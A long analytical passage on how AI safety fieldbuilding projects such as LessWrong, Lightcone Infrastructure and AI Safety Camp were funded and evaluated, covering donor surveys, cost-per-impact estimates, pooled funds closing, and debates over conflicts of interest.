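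His alternative relies on funders to judge the evaluators. By default, every funder and evaluator can see all the rankings. Evaluators can explain their choices in writing or debate them in recorded discussions, and a funder who suspects an evaluator of favouritism can stop following them. Habryka suggests that funders who don't already trust an evaluator spend about 10 hours assessing the evaluators. That may be enough protection for Tallinn, but someone who gave $500 to the LTFF in 2023 can't see the rankings or withdraw the money. Parikh tells such donors that the managers they trusted still decide how to spend their money.

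Lightcone's staff can also influence the outcome before the evaluators start. They read every application and rate it from one to five stars. A commenter on the launch asked whether this would steer money towards what the staff liked. Evaluators don't have to read everything, so a poor rating could mean that few of them open that application.

The evaluators' fee creates a different problem for small projects. An evaluator whom funders trust with $2 million earns $40,000, whether the money goes to one large organisation or to a hundred $20,000 projects. The hundred small grants take far more work. Habryka believes many of the best grants are small, but his evaluators will have to look for them out of conviction, because the fee doesn't reward the extra effort.

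Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, was more enthusiastic. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, he called the platform a strong version of an "urgently needed and excellent idea". He knew SFF's process well from taking part in it four times, but he was also a paid evaluator for the new platform, which he disclosed.

### Small donors and AI fortunes

Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, is also closing a pooled fund, the Emerging Challenges Fund. In 2025 the fund received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors, according to Longview, or about $690 each. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to charity, runs a fund for reducing global catastrophic risks. Since 2023 that fund had passed donors' money on to the LTFF and the Emerging Challenges Fund.

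In 2026 Giving What We Can approached eight possible replacements, but only a fund for nuclear weapons policy was ready to be evaluated. Giving What We Can will send donations that arrived before October to the two closing funds for their final rounds. It will hold most later donations until it has evaluated more funds in early 2027, according to its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. In the meantime, it lists the Transformative AI Fund as an option but doesn't yet recommend it.

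Individual donors also have less advice to rely on. In *Giving Tuesday* (2026), Mowshowitz wrote that he had not had time to update his long guide to nonprofits, and instead gave his current views, focusing on Lightcone Commons.

Much larger sums may be on the way. EA Funds cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that people who have grown rich from AI could add between $37 billion and $100 billion a year to what donors intend to give. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported in September that about $40 billion a year depended on two companies' stock market listings. Anthropic has since gone public. These figures cover all causes, and people don't always give what they intend to, but even the low end of Ransohoff's range is about 25,000 times what the Emerging Challenges Fund raised in 2025.

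EA Funds argues that this makes early grants more urgent. Large donors need organisations that can use their money, and new organisations usually start with small grants. Ransohoff thinks the next 12 to 18 months will strongly affect whether enough of these organisations exist in time. About 36 gifts of $690 would pay for a first grant of $25,000.

The argument shows why small grants matter, but they don't have to come from small donors. The Transformative AI Fund started with about $1 million and says it could use several times as much, an amount one early Anthropic employee might be able to give. The case for small donors is stronger when they know something grantmakers don't. EA Funds concedes that well-connected donors may find better projects than a fund does, and many of the people who gave to AI Safety Camp and LessWrong had seen the work from the inside.

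Small donors may also be more dependable if AI companies lose much of their value. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely it was that the leading companies' value or revenue would fall by about 80% within two years. One respondent quoted a 10% estimate from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz, like the companies' employees, had much of their wealth tied to AI. A crash could therefore hurt most of the field's large funders at once, along with the organizations they support, as FTX's collapse hurt Lightcone and AI Safety Camp in 2022.

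A software engineer who gives $500 a year might lose their job in the same crash, which some Anthropic employees thought would bring down the whole economy. Another person suggested to Chen that the loss might not matter much, because money for AI safety would be less useful if AI had stalled. But LessWrong would still need money for its servers, as would the hotel in Blackpool to feed its guests.

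## What the money bought: surveys and evaluations

The number of people working full-time on reducing the risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to more than a thousand by 2025, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding* by 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity. The charity attributes much of the growth to recruitment, training and community infrastructure. But some of these people would have entered the field anyway as public interest in AI grew, and nobody knows how many.

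The usual argument for funding this work is that it multiplies what one person can contribute. A researcher who persuades an equally talented friend to spend a career on AI safety adds about as much as they would with a second career of their own. Bergal (2026), in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, points out that this depends on how easily people can change others' career choices. She makes grants for such work at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, and much of her evidence comes from two surveys the foundation ran in 2020 and 2023.

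### Whom Open Philanthropy asked

In the autumn of 2020, Open Philanthropy asked 242 people what had helped them, and 217 answered. Most worked, or wanted to work, on risks from AI, on dangerous pathogens or on building the effective altruism movement. Eli Rose, who ran the survey with his colleague Claire Zabel, wanted the results to guide the foundation's grants.

Advisers in each field recommended respondents whose careers they thought especially valuable, and nobody could volunteer. As a rough test, an adviser had to prefer that their second-favourite organisation lose a $150,000 donation than that the person be shut out of the field. Some advisers worked for organisations on the questionnaire, which Rose acknowledges as a possible source of bias. Each respondent received $200 and took about three hours.

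The foundation then gave each respondent a weight, its best guess at how much good that person's career would do. One adviser proposed weights for all 217 from career summaries, and others changed the ones they disagreed with. Two people with a weight of 25 counted as much as one with a weight of 50. Most weights were below 100, but a few were much larger, so a handful of people could change the results a lot. Rose stresses that the weights were guesses and says he would later have changed some of them.

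Rose warns in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the sample consisted almost entirely of success stories. Someone who read LessWrong for a year, disliked the people there and gave up on AI safety would not have received an invitation. The survey can therefore show what successful people believe helped them, but little about how many others the same forum or workshop drove away. Even these successful respondents reacted negatively to forums, books and organisations associated with rationalists more often than to the rest.

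### Second place in a short table

Open Philanthropy asked about 34 organisations, written works and meeting places by name. A respondent could say that one of them had slightly helped (1 point), helped (3) or helped a lot (10), or had hindered to the same degrees, which took points away. Nobody could give the top or bottom rating more than three times. The foundation added up the answers like this:

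net weighted impact points = sum over all respondents of (respondent's weight × points given)

Someone with a weight of 40 who said LessWrong had helped would add 120 points to its total. Dividing an organisation's costs by its points gives a cost per point. Habryka published part of the resulting table four years later, in Lightcone Infrastructure's *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*.

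| Organisation | Cost per net weighted impact point |
|---|---|
| SPARC, a summer programme for talented teenagers | $9 |
| LessWrong 2.0 | $46 |
| 80,000 Hours | $88 |
| CEA, including the EA Forum | $223 |
| CFAR | $273 |

LessWrong's cost per point was about half that of 80,000 Hours and a sixth that of CFAR, the charity that had sponsored LessWrong. These ratios are more useful than the dollar amounts, which mean little on their own because the scale of the weights is arbitrary.

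LessWrong did well because it was cheap. When Rose compared total influence without adjusting for cost, he put LessWrong in a second tier, even after combining the old and new sites. The first tier included 80,000 Hours, CEA, local and university groups, and the writings of Yudkowsky and the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Peter Singer. Respondents were supposed to credit Yudkowsky's essays separately, although many had first appeared on LessWrong.

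The cost looks low partly because the table leaves out the value of volunteers' time, which accounted for most of the work at SPARC, and the pay that LessWrong's founders gave up. Open Philanthropy also chose organisations partly by how easily it could get their budgets, so LessWrong came second among only a handful. However, LessWrong 2.0 had less time to influence people, because it opened in September 2017 and Rose thinks most of the influences they reported dated from 2015 to 2018.

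The highest-scoring of the 34 projects got about 40 times as many points as the lowest, and none got more than a tenth of the total. Before seeing the results, Rose and Zabel had thought that a few projects might be more than 100 times as influential as the others. The narrower spread is mildly encouraging for small donors, since it suggests that a project outside the top few can still matter.

### How the question changes the answer

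Before showing people the list of 34, Open Philanthropy asked them to name the four things in their lives that had most increased the good they expected to do. About 62% of the answers either were too general to assign to a particular person or project or named something unrelated to the movement, such as a supportive family.

The two methods produced different rankings. Local effective altruism groups came first, or tied for first, when people answered from memory, but fourth or seventh when they chose from the list. Open Philanthropy came first or second with the list and thirteenth or fifteenth without it. Rose closely checked a sample of 50 respondents and found that about a fifth contradicted themselves by choosing something from the list over an item they had earlier called more important.

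A list can remind people of help they had forgotten, but it can also lead them to answer an easier question, such as whether they like an organisation. Open Philanthropy asked the questions, the answers were not anonymous, and many respondents worked for its grantees or might want a grant themselves. Rose didn't know which method was more accurate and recommended weighting them about equally.

### Mentions per million dollars

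The 2023 survey had 329 respondents. Bergal reports that 60%, answering without a list, named at least one organisation or programme her team was funding among their four main influences. Respondents also chose their top four from a list. In Lightcone's 2024 appeal, Habryka divided the number of times they chose each project by what it had spent from 2020 to early 2023.

He printed 6.4 mentions per million dollars for 80,000 Hours and 6.8 for Lightcone, which put Lightcone first. The first figure follows from 125 mentions and a budget of $6 million a year if the period was about 3.25 years:

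125 ÷ ($6 million × 3.25) = 6.4 per million dollars

Lightcone had 55 mentions, 40 for LessWrong and 15 for its other work, and spent about $2.3 million a year. Over the same period this comes to 7.4, so Habryka's figure was too low for his own organisation. But Lightcone's lead disappears in the answers people gave without being shown a list.

| Project | Estimated budget per year | Mentions with a list | Per $1 million | Mentions without a list | Per $1 million |
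|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone, including LessWrong | $2.3 million | 55 | 7.4 | 15 | 2.0 |
| 80,000 Hours | $6 million | 125 | 6.4 | 66 | 3.4 |
| University groups | $5 million | 90 | 5.5 | 82 | 5.0 |
| Effective altruism conferences | $6 million | 70 | 3.6 | 38 | 1.9 |

University groups lose hardly any mentions, but Lightcone loses almost three-quarters of its mentions and falls from first to third, roughly level with the conferences. It seems that many people appreciate LessWrong when someone brings it up, but few think of it first when they explain how they came to their work. The list may inflate LessWrong's importance, or people may overlook a website they read every week.

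Even the first ranking is fragile. The budgets are partly guesses, and if Lightcone had spent $2.7 million a year instead of $2.3 million, 80,000 Hours would have ranked higher. One person could choose both LessWrong and Lightcone's other work and be counted twice. Habryka left out Yudkowsky's writing, which had 45 mentions, because he didn't know what it had cost. He called the exercise an abuse of numbers and thought it showed only that Lightcone could compete with the best projects.

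The larger problem is that an average can't show whether Rose was right that each extra dollar for Lightcone achieved much less than the one before.

Habryka also tried other measures. Advertising on LessWrong would earn only about $40,000 a year, but buying its 20 million yearly page views at $2 a click, a typical American price, would cost about $40 million. The first figure is what advertisers would pay to appear beside the essays and the second is what it would cost to bring readers to them, so neither depends on whether reading the essays does any good.

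His attempts to measure the quality of readers' thinking are also inconclusive. In the 2025 appeal, Lightcone Infrastructure credited LessWrong with early interest in deep learning, cryptocurrency, COVID and the failure of many scientific results to replicate. These examples are impressive, but a fair test would also include the subjects that excited the forum and came to nothing.

In the same appeal, Habryka credited Lightcone with about 7% of the impact of Yudkowsky and Soares's book and 35% of the impact of the report on the Democratic Party, in addition to its disputed 30% of *AI 2027*. He based the 35% figure on a guess that Lightcone's website had increased the report's impact by 60% to 70%. He also guessed that *AI 2027* had helped the world, but wrote that this was "certainly not obvious".

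### One new researcher for $12,000 to $30,000

AI Safety Camp's organisers commissioned Arb Research, a consultancy, to estimate how many people had become AI safety researchers because of the camp. Arb thought the research done in a short programme for newcomers was unlikely to do much good, so it focused on what participants did later.

Arb surveyed participants and promised not to share their stories without permission. Because the most satisfied participants may be the most likely to answer a survey, it also looked up the careers of 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. It compared their involvement in AI safety research before and after the camp, and judged whether those who had become more involved would have succeeded anyway.

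It concluded that 5% to 10% of participants plausibly became AI safety researchers through the camp. AI Safety Camp gave donors a preliminary estimate of about $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher. Together, these ranges imply that the camp spent $1,200 to $1,500 per participant, so most of the uncertainty is about how many participants became researchers because of it.

The 5% to 10% is between five and ten of the 101 people, so if Arb was wrong about three of them, the cost per researcher could change by half or more. Arb also tracked the fourth to sixth camps, while donors were considering a later format in which research leads chose their own teams. Sam Holton, who led the study, thought it would be interesting to repeat the analysis on the much larger eighth camp.

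Holton also tried to compare the camp with a student course run by the Center for AI Safety. He assumed that a new researcher would do the equivalent of ten years of good research, after discounting later years, and used the higher cost:

10 years ÷ $30,000 = about 333 years of research per $1 million

This was close to the Center's own estimate for its course. But the result depends directly on the ten years. If the average recruit stayed for three years, the result would drop to 100. Holton noted that the answer also depends heavily on how soon one expects powerful AI.

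Arb Research disclosed that its directors, Misha and Gavin, had both attended the camp and had friends in the community. Gavin gave the work to Holton, who had no connection with the camp, though the directors and the organisers could comment before publication. In the comments on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, Ellen agreed that the connections were a reason to take the report "with a grain of salt".

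Some critics thought that a few exceptional people do most of the useful work, and counting new researchers also doesn't address their objection. Linsefors accepted that this mattered, and had asked Arb to interview the most successful alumni for a second report. She also said that one participant in the previous camp had regretted joining because learning something else would have been a better use of the time.

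Rose, who led the Open Philanthropy team that had turned the camp down, later wrote that the organisers' part in protests against AI had not been a factor. He didn't give the team's reasons, so donors who wanted a second opinion knew only that it had rejected the camp.

### The newer training programmes

For its *Survey results* (2025), 80,000 Hours asked 38 people who ran leading AI safety organisations how candidates could prepare for a job. They mentioned BlueDot's courses most often, followed by the Talos Fellowship, MATS and the fellowships of the Centre for the Governance of AI. AI Safety Camp was not in the top six. The question suits programmes for people who have already chosen the field, while the camp is partly meant to help people decide whether to enter it.

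MATS reports that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work on AI safety and that 10% founded organisations in the field. The 80% figure is at least eight times Arb's rate for the camp, but MATS counts everyone who works in AI safety afterwards, including those who would have done so without it, whereas Arb tried to exclude such people. MATS is also much more selective, so its participants had better prospects to begin with. A fairer comparison would follow the careers of applicants whom MATS only just rejected.

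The value of an additional newcomer may also have fallen. By 2026 more than 20 research fellowships expected to train a total of 2,000 to 2,500 people in a year, about twice as many as the whole field had employed full-time in 2025. MATS interviewed employers and funders for a 2026 analysis and found that many organisations lacked the capacity to take on junior researchers. Arb's price of $12,000 to $30,000 was for a researcher who found useful work, so a trainee who can't find a job would not count as one.

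### Three programmes, one founder

Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, is one of AI Safety Camp's best-known alumni, and Linsefors cited his publications to defend the camp. But Hobbhahn received a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund in 2022 to do safety research alongside his doctorate, and he developed the plan for Apollo at MATS in early 2023. When Bergal asked him what had mattered most, he said that Apollo would not exist without MATS and that the grant had been very important, but he didn't mention the camp.

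All three programmes could correctly include him in their results if he would not have become a founder had any one of them been missing. But a donor who added up their reports would count three founders instead of one. If each programme spent $30,000 for every researcher it counted, a person who needed all three would have cost $90,000.

Evaluators can also give courses too little credit. Suppose either of two similar courses would have been enough to bring someone into AI safety. Closing just one would have made no difference to that person, so a careful evaluator would credit neither, even though closing both would have lost the recruit.

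Rose dealt with a small version of this problem by splitting credit equally between MIRI and CFAR for workshops they ran together. This avoids counting the same person twice, but a donor to an emergency appeal needs to know what would happen if one of the organisations closed, and can't learn that from equal shares.

Funders also compete for credit. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* invites readers to think of junior people they respect and search for their names together with the fund's. Many of those people probably did receive grants, but the search can't show whether they would have found other money, and it misses grantees who later left the field.

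### When a success does harm

OpenAI ranked much higher in the 2020 survey when Open Philanthropy weighted the responses, because OpenAI's employees tended to have high weights and said their employer had increased the good they expected to do. The foundation would therefore have counted a camp participant who went to work there as a success, but the camp's organisers would have considered it a failure, given Ellen and Linsefors's view of such jobs.

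The most serious version of this worry concerns the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. One commenter on Bergal's post argued that people concerned about AI risk had, loosely speaking, caused these companies to be founded. If community infrastructure deserves blame for that, the commenter thought, it has probably done much more harm than good.

Habryka found this conclusion plausible but not obvious. He argued that anyone who counts the harm that broadly has to count the benefits as broadly, including a public record of people who worried about the problem for years and whom others now turn to for ideas. Bergal agreed. She doubted that the movement had sped up AI enough to take away much useful preparation time, and thought that without the movement people would be facing the same risks more blindly. She also expected new training programmes to have much less effect on the speed of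 AI than the early ones, since the industry now attracts vast amounts of money and talent on its own.

It is easier to measure how many alumni go on to make AI more capable. A commenter imagined a field with 10,000 researchers working on capabilities and 1,000 on safety. If a programme added 500 to each group, the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers would still fall from 10:1 to 7:1. From MATS's published analysis, the commenter estimated that only about 3 alumni worked on capabilities for every 100 on safety. Someone at MATS then gave a ratio of 8 safety alumni to 1 in capabilities from its longer-term career data. That is about 12 in capabilities for every 100 on safety, four times the commenter's estimate.

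Even the less favorable figure looks good if one safety researcher offsets several people who build more powerful systems. The person at MATS thought one researcher might offset as many as 100 of them. Another participant doubted that the two groups were so easy to separate. Research that makes today's AI systems more reliable also makes them easier to sell, and it may bring more powerful systems sooner without making them safer.

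LessWrong can't count its alumni in this way, but its best evidence of influence has the same problem. Habryka told donors that LessWrong's ideas had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of five big AI companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, DeepMind and xAI). He offered this as a sign that important people read the site. He also thought there was a decent chance that the wider community around it had done about as much harm as good.

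## Who paid, and what it says about the field

People often claim that large foundations seldom paid directly for AI safety's forums and camps. Six projects from the field's early years allow a rough test. In the table, large foundations include Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund but not the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), because for years most of SFF's money came from one donor, Jaan Tallinn.

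| Project | Began | First funder and sum | First grant from a large foundation | Largest known funder | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong 2.0, now Lightcone Infrastructure | 2017 | CEA, $80,000 | Open Philanthropy in 2020, after about 2½ years | Open Philanthropy, $8.2 million | Open |
| AI Alignment Forum | 2018 | BERI, CEA and three individuals, sums unknown | None of its own | Same as LessWrong | Open |
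| AI Safety Camp | 2018 | CEA, MIRI and private individuals, €13,614 | FTX Future Fund in 2022, after about 4 years | SFF and Tallinn, up to $360,000 | Seeking money for a twelfth camp |
| EA Hotel (CEEALAR) | 2018 | Greg Colbourn, £130,000 for the building | None known | SFF, as of 2023 | Open |
| RAISE | 2017 | AI safety organisations, sums unknown | None known | An unnamed research group | Closed in 2019 |
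| AISafety.com Reading Group | By January 2017 | The host's own time | None known | The host | Meets weekly |

The claim holds up well if every project counts equally. Open Philanthropy is known to have made a grant by name to only one of the six, LessWrong. The camp had to freeze most of its FTX money before spending it.

Measured in dollars, however, two foundations, Open Philanthropy and FTX, supplied about 72% of the roughly $17 million that LessWrong and Lightcone are known to have received by the end of 2023. FTX gave about $4 million and Open Philanthropy gave $8.22 million. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* lists 2022 grants of $4.5 million over two years, and its *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) lists another $2.96 million. The foundation had given LessWrong $760,000 before these grants, according to the EA Forum.

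That share is probably too high, because the $17 million leaves out whatever SFF gave after mid-2022. If SFF gave another $4 million, about as much as FTX gave, the two foundations' share would still be almost 60%.

The claim therefore describes LessWrong well until early 2020, and again after Good Ventures withdrew in 2024. In between, large foundations paid most of its costs. Even the early period is less clear, because Open Philanthropy probably financed the CEA grant that started the new site.

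### Why free services need gifts

Anyone can read LessWrong without paying, and an extra reader costs the site almost nothing. Charging for access would drive away the newcomers and writers it wants, so it has to find the money elsewhere. Advertising is the obvious candidate. Lightcone Infrastructure based its low estimate on 20 million page views a year and a typical rate of $2 per thousand:

20,000,000 ÷ 1,000 × $2 = $40,000

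LessWrong costs more than $1 million a year, so advertisements would cover less than 4% of that.

Habryka also estimated the income in other ways. Readers spend about 12 million minutes a year on the site. If they saw an advertisement every six minutes, as he guessed YouTube viewers do, and advertisers paid YouTube's American rate of $15 per thousand views, LessWrong would earn $30,000 a year. Sponsorship might double or triple that. He also estimated that the site had between 3,000 and 30,000 active users, as big social networks count them. At Reddit's income per user, the site would earn $75,000 to $750,000, and at Facebook's, $600,000 to $6 million. Only income at Facebook's rate could cover the costs, and a forum with a handful of staff is unlikely to sell advertising as well as Facebook does.

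Lightcone does much better financially when it can turn away people who don't pay. More than 600 people came to LessOnline, its 2025 conference for bloggers, which made a profit of $50,000 to $100,000. Inkhaven, the month-long writing programme, charged its 41 residents $2,000 to $4,000 each, though about half needed financial help. It also raised about $75,000 from sponsors. Habryka thinks the programme still cost Lightcone about $50,000 overall, mainly because the venue could have hosted other paying clients that month.

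The forum has to rely on its users' sense of fairness instead. In the simplest version of Greenblatt's rule, everyone pays an equal share. With 3,000 active users and a budget of $1 million, each would owe about $333. But the rule raises the full amount only if everybody follows it:

money raised = share of users who follow the rule × budget

If one user in ten pays, the site gets $100,000. They could make up the difference by giving ten times as much, but then they would be paying for everyone else, which the rule was supposed to avoid. Greenblatt's $3,000 was about nine times the equal share in this example. He may have expected richer users to give more, or many users to give nothing.

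Another donor tried to estimate how much LessWrong had been worth to him. He found it hard to put a price on what he had read, but he realised the site deserved some credit for his move from academic mathematics to AI safety research, and so for part of his income. He gave $5,000. A third donor had arrived at $800 or $900 in a similar way and rounded up to $1,000 to get the T-shirt.

These donors were mostly paying for something they had already received. They could have kept the benefit without giving, so they gave out of gratitude and because they wanted the site to survive. One large donor can matter more than many donors like these. Drethelin's $150,000 gift was 50 times the size of Greenblatt's.

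A shared service has a further disadvantage when donors compare charities. One donor, whose assessment Lightcone quoted in its appeal, imagined ten kinds of AI safety work, each worth one point for a given donation. If Lightcone made all ten 20% better, a donation to it would be worth two points:

10 × 1 × 20% = 2

That is twice as good as the average project. But the donor thought well-directed policy work was worth five points, so they preferred to fund that. The numbers are invented, but they show how a forum could be many people's second choice and still struggle to raise money. The forum is a better choice for donors who don't know which kind of work matters most, since those who are sure will usually fund that work directly.

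AI Safety Camp made another case for paying to keep a service open. Its organisers argued in 2025 that governments and other institutions were becoming aware of AI's risks and might later want many more trained people. If the organisers had left for other jobs by then, they argued, rebuilding the camp from scratch would cost more than keeping it going. This is a good argument for a small budget, but any struggling organisation could make it, and a donor still has to decide whether anyone would miss the camp enough to rebuild it.

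### Was it the cost of small grants?

The work of assessing a small grant best explains the funding pattern of the early years. Open Philanthropy was willing to support rationalists, and reports giving CFAR, LessWrong's legal parent, $1 million in 2018 and another $375,000 in 2020. LessWrong had started on less than $100,000. Since Open Philanthropy already supported the parent charity, it may not have thought a separate investigation of the forum was worth the time.

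Small grants still take work to evaluate when a pooled fund makes them. In 2020 the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made 34 grants from 211 applications. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* records 263 grants from 878 applications in the year to March 2023. The number of grants rose nearly eightfold, while the average grant stayed at about $35,000 to $38,000. The fund's managers generally worked between 3 and 10 hours a week, and EA Funds had one full-time employee. Half of applicants waited more than 29 days for an answer.

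SFF has the same difficulty. Each evaluator in its 2026 round was supposed to spend 30 hours and had more than 200 applications to consider, even after a first selection, which comes to about nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz said he had consistently spent more than 30 hours on SFF rounds, sometimes several times more, and still felt badly short of time.

If foundations don't fund small projects because they lack time to assess them, we would expect them to reject most of them before judging their quality. Their records of rejected applications, with the hours spent on each, could show whether they do. Lightcone Commons should provide a second test, because its funders share the work of assessment. If small projects still get little money there, lack of time to assess them was probably not the main obstacle.

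This explanation doesn't hold for Lightcone after 2023. Open Philanthropy had funded the team several times and twice surveyed people about its influence, so it could have assessed another grant with fairly little effort.

### Or the funders' reputations?

Concern about reputation fits Lightcone's later history much better. It played a part both when Moskovitz withdrew and when Parikh and his colleagues closed the LTFF.

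But reputation can't easily explain why LessWrong had to wait until 2020. Open Philanthropy was supporting CFAR and MIRI in 2018, and both were at least as closely tied to the rationalist community as LessWrong was. Either the risk to Open Philanthropy's reputation grew later, or Moskovitz became less willing to accept it.

It would help to compare what the same donors support publicly and privately. From January 2022 to April 2023, 11% of the money the LTFF recommended went to grants that it did not report publicly. If controversial projects received a much larger share of this money than of the publicly reported money, that would suggest publicity had been discouraging donors from funding them. The comparison would have to allow for applicants who wanted privacy for their own reasons.

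According to Lightcone Infrastructure, newer grant programmes, such as those of the British research agency ARIA and the AI companies, can pay for AI safety research but not for the infrastructure that supports it. Such funders would be unable to support LessWrong even if they thought highly of it.

### Or doubts about the projects themselves?

Some projects may have lacked money because assessors thought they weren't good enough. RAISE's funders said this about its course, and Habryka had similar doubts about AI Safety Camp's later editions.

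AI Safety Camp told donors that the same person had evaluated it for SFF and the LTFF in the previous round. He had been too busy to look closely, but guessed that he was not very interested in most of the projects. The two funders' apparent doubts may therefore have reflected one person's impression. The organisers partly blamed themselves, because they had spent little time getting to know funders or explaining their views to them.

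The best way to settle this would be for several people who had never met the organisers to judge a sample of accepted and rejected projects without knowing which were which. If they ranked the camp's projects as low as the funders did, it would be harder to blame the lack of money on overwork or personal connections.

### Or friendships, or a wish for independence?

Friendships have both helped and hurt these projects. Habryka's connections kept Lightcone from applying to the LTFF and reduced what it got from SFF. Conflict-of-interest rules push an organisation towards individual donors, who can give to their friends without anyone's approval. These rules explain why Lightcone gets less from pooled funds, but not why a foundation with its own staff would stop giving.

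SFF could measure the rule's effect by asking evaluators with a conflict of interest to write down what they would have recommended, without counting their answers, and comparing these with the other evaluators' recommendations. If both groups favoured similar amounts, the rule would be costing Lightcone money that evaluators without a conflict also thought it deserved. If those with a conflict wanted to give far more, either they knew something important or they were biased, and SFF would still have to find out which.

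The organisers' wish for independence explains the least. Ellen and Linsefors did not want a funder to influence their choice of research topics, but they still approached Open Philanthropy for money. Habryka wrote in 2024 that it would be better for the people who benefit from LessWrong and Lighthaven to support them than for large philanthropists to do so on thin evidence, but a year later he promised to apply to any institutional programme that would consider an organisation like Lightcone. The strongest evidence of a wish for independence would be projects turning down grants or choosing not to apply to suitable programmes. The camp comes closest to this, but its organisers also thought they didn't fit the foundation's programmes.

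### A community that teaches itself

Some people think the way AI safety paid for its forums and camps shows how the field understood itself. On the most flattering interpretation, the field was a community that thought together outside the universities and trained its own newcomers.

The founders wrote as if this was what they were building. In 2017 Habryka listed the old LessWrong's strengths, starting with the chance to contribute to intellectual progress without formal credentials. He called the best writers the community's graduate students and tenured professors, and thought LessWrong could turn a beginner into a contributor much faster than a university, which needs four years or more. Salamon's hope for a single shared conversation and Linsefors's search for people to do research with fit the same aim.

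Habryka also remembers asking Paul Christiano how to get more people to work on a neglected approach to alignment. Christiano said that when he wanted something to happen, one of the first things he did was write a blog post arguing for it, and that surprisingly often someone then solved the problem.

The donor who had found readers faster on LessWrong than in academic philosophy expected the site to matter less in future, because people could now discuss powerful AI in many other places. He also worried that the public might take the subject less seriously if it associated the risks with "nerdy weirdos" instead of esteemed professors such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In that case, he thought, the site might have done more harm than good.

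Universities were part of the field from early on, which counts against this interpretation. Open Philanthropy was paying for research at Oxford and Berkeley while Habryka was rebuilding LessWrong, and Berkeley researchers were writing for the AI Alignment Forum. University teaching has also drawn on LessWrong. David Bau, a professor who studies the inner workings of AI models, has introduced students to the subject with a LessWrong post about the "logit lens", a way of seeing what a language model would predict partway through its calculations.

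The best reply is that few universities taught the subject in 2017, so the field needed its own forums and courses even though some of its members had university jobs. But the evidence for this is what the founders wrote and built, not who funded them, since their plans would have been the same if a large foundation had openly paid the first $80,000.

### A circle of friends

The least flattering interpretation is that a small group of friends was funding itself. A former LTFF manager came close to saying this in a comment on *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*. According to the comment, the managers had little time and relied heavily on people they knew, so applicants known in the community were much more likely to get money. The fund easily found rationalists and effective altruists to support, but often missed promising people outside those groups. The manager left for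 lack of time and decided not to return, sceptical of a system that moved money "primarily within existing social circles with relatively little supervision".

The connections are easy to find. In its 2025 appeal, Lightcone Infrastructure quoted at length from a donor guide in which Mowshowitz had called Lightcone his top choice for donations. Mowshowitz disclosed that he is on the board of CFAR, Lightcone's former parent, and has known everyone involved for a long time. He wrote, "So I am conflicted here." A podcast host who interviewed Habryka about LessWrong first disclosed that he had received money from the LTFF and could use Lightcone's offices for free.

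Some of the ties are now institutional. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, one of the funders on Lightcone Commons, became a programme of Lightcone in 2025, although Parikh still plays a large part in leading it.

Friendship didn't guarantee money, however. The LTFF funded only about 30% of applications in the year to March 2023. Habryka knew AI Safety Camp well and had supported it four times before he decided against another grant. Lightcone's two largest known funders by 2023 were Open Philanthropy and FTX, and neither was a group of Habryka's friends. Good Ventures ended its support even though several people at Open Philanthropy thought well of LessWrong.

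Defenders can also say that knowing an applicant gives a grantmaker useful evidence. A stranger would have needed much longer than Beckstead did to decide on the 2017 grant to Critch's charity. The former LTFF manager's own remedy was to hire full-time managers from a wider pool and give them more support. If that is the right remedy, some of the favouritism came from lack of time, because trusting a friend's opinion is the quickest way to assess a small grant.

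Good work by successful applicants can't settle whether the funding system is insular, because the people harmed by an insular system are the ones it overlooks. It would be more useful to track equally qualified applicants with and without friends at the funds. A commenter on *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* called such conflicts of interest inevitable in so small a field, but that excuse is weaker now than it was in 2017.

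### Whoever was willing to pay

A third possibility is that the pattern may show only who was willing to pay at the time. The people asking for the money often described it this way. AI Safety Camp told donors in 2025, "Without private donors, we cannot continue this program." The same year, Habryka wrote that it felt "pretty crazy" for LessWrong and Lighthaven to depend mainly on individuals when institutions supplied so much of the rest of the field's money. He described this as a result of constraints on the institutions rather than something he had designed into Lightcone.

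LessWrong's history supports him. Its main funders changed completely between 2017 and 2025, from a small grants programme to two large foundations and then to Tallinn, other wealthy individuals and the site's own users. If the funding reflected how the field saw itself, that view should have changed too. But in the 2025 appeal Habryka described much the same purpose for LessWrong as he had in 2017, sometimes in similar words.

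The large grants let the team expand from running a website to buying a hotel. Funders can greatly influence an organisation's size and ambitions, even when its founders' motives stay the same.

The best reply is that people chose to give and explained why. Greenblatt called his gift "cooperative and virtuous". The camp's alumni gave $50 or $100 because it had helped them find work or collaborators. The founders of LessWrong 2.0 accepted low pay to rebuild a site they loved, and Linsefors and Ellen ran a whole camp without pay. These decisions are good evidence of what the projects meant to the people closest to them, but weaker evidence about the field as a whole. More than a thousand people were working full-time on AI risk by 2025, but the camp's appeal that year drew only 24 donations.
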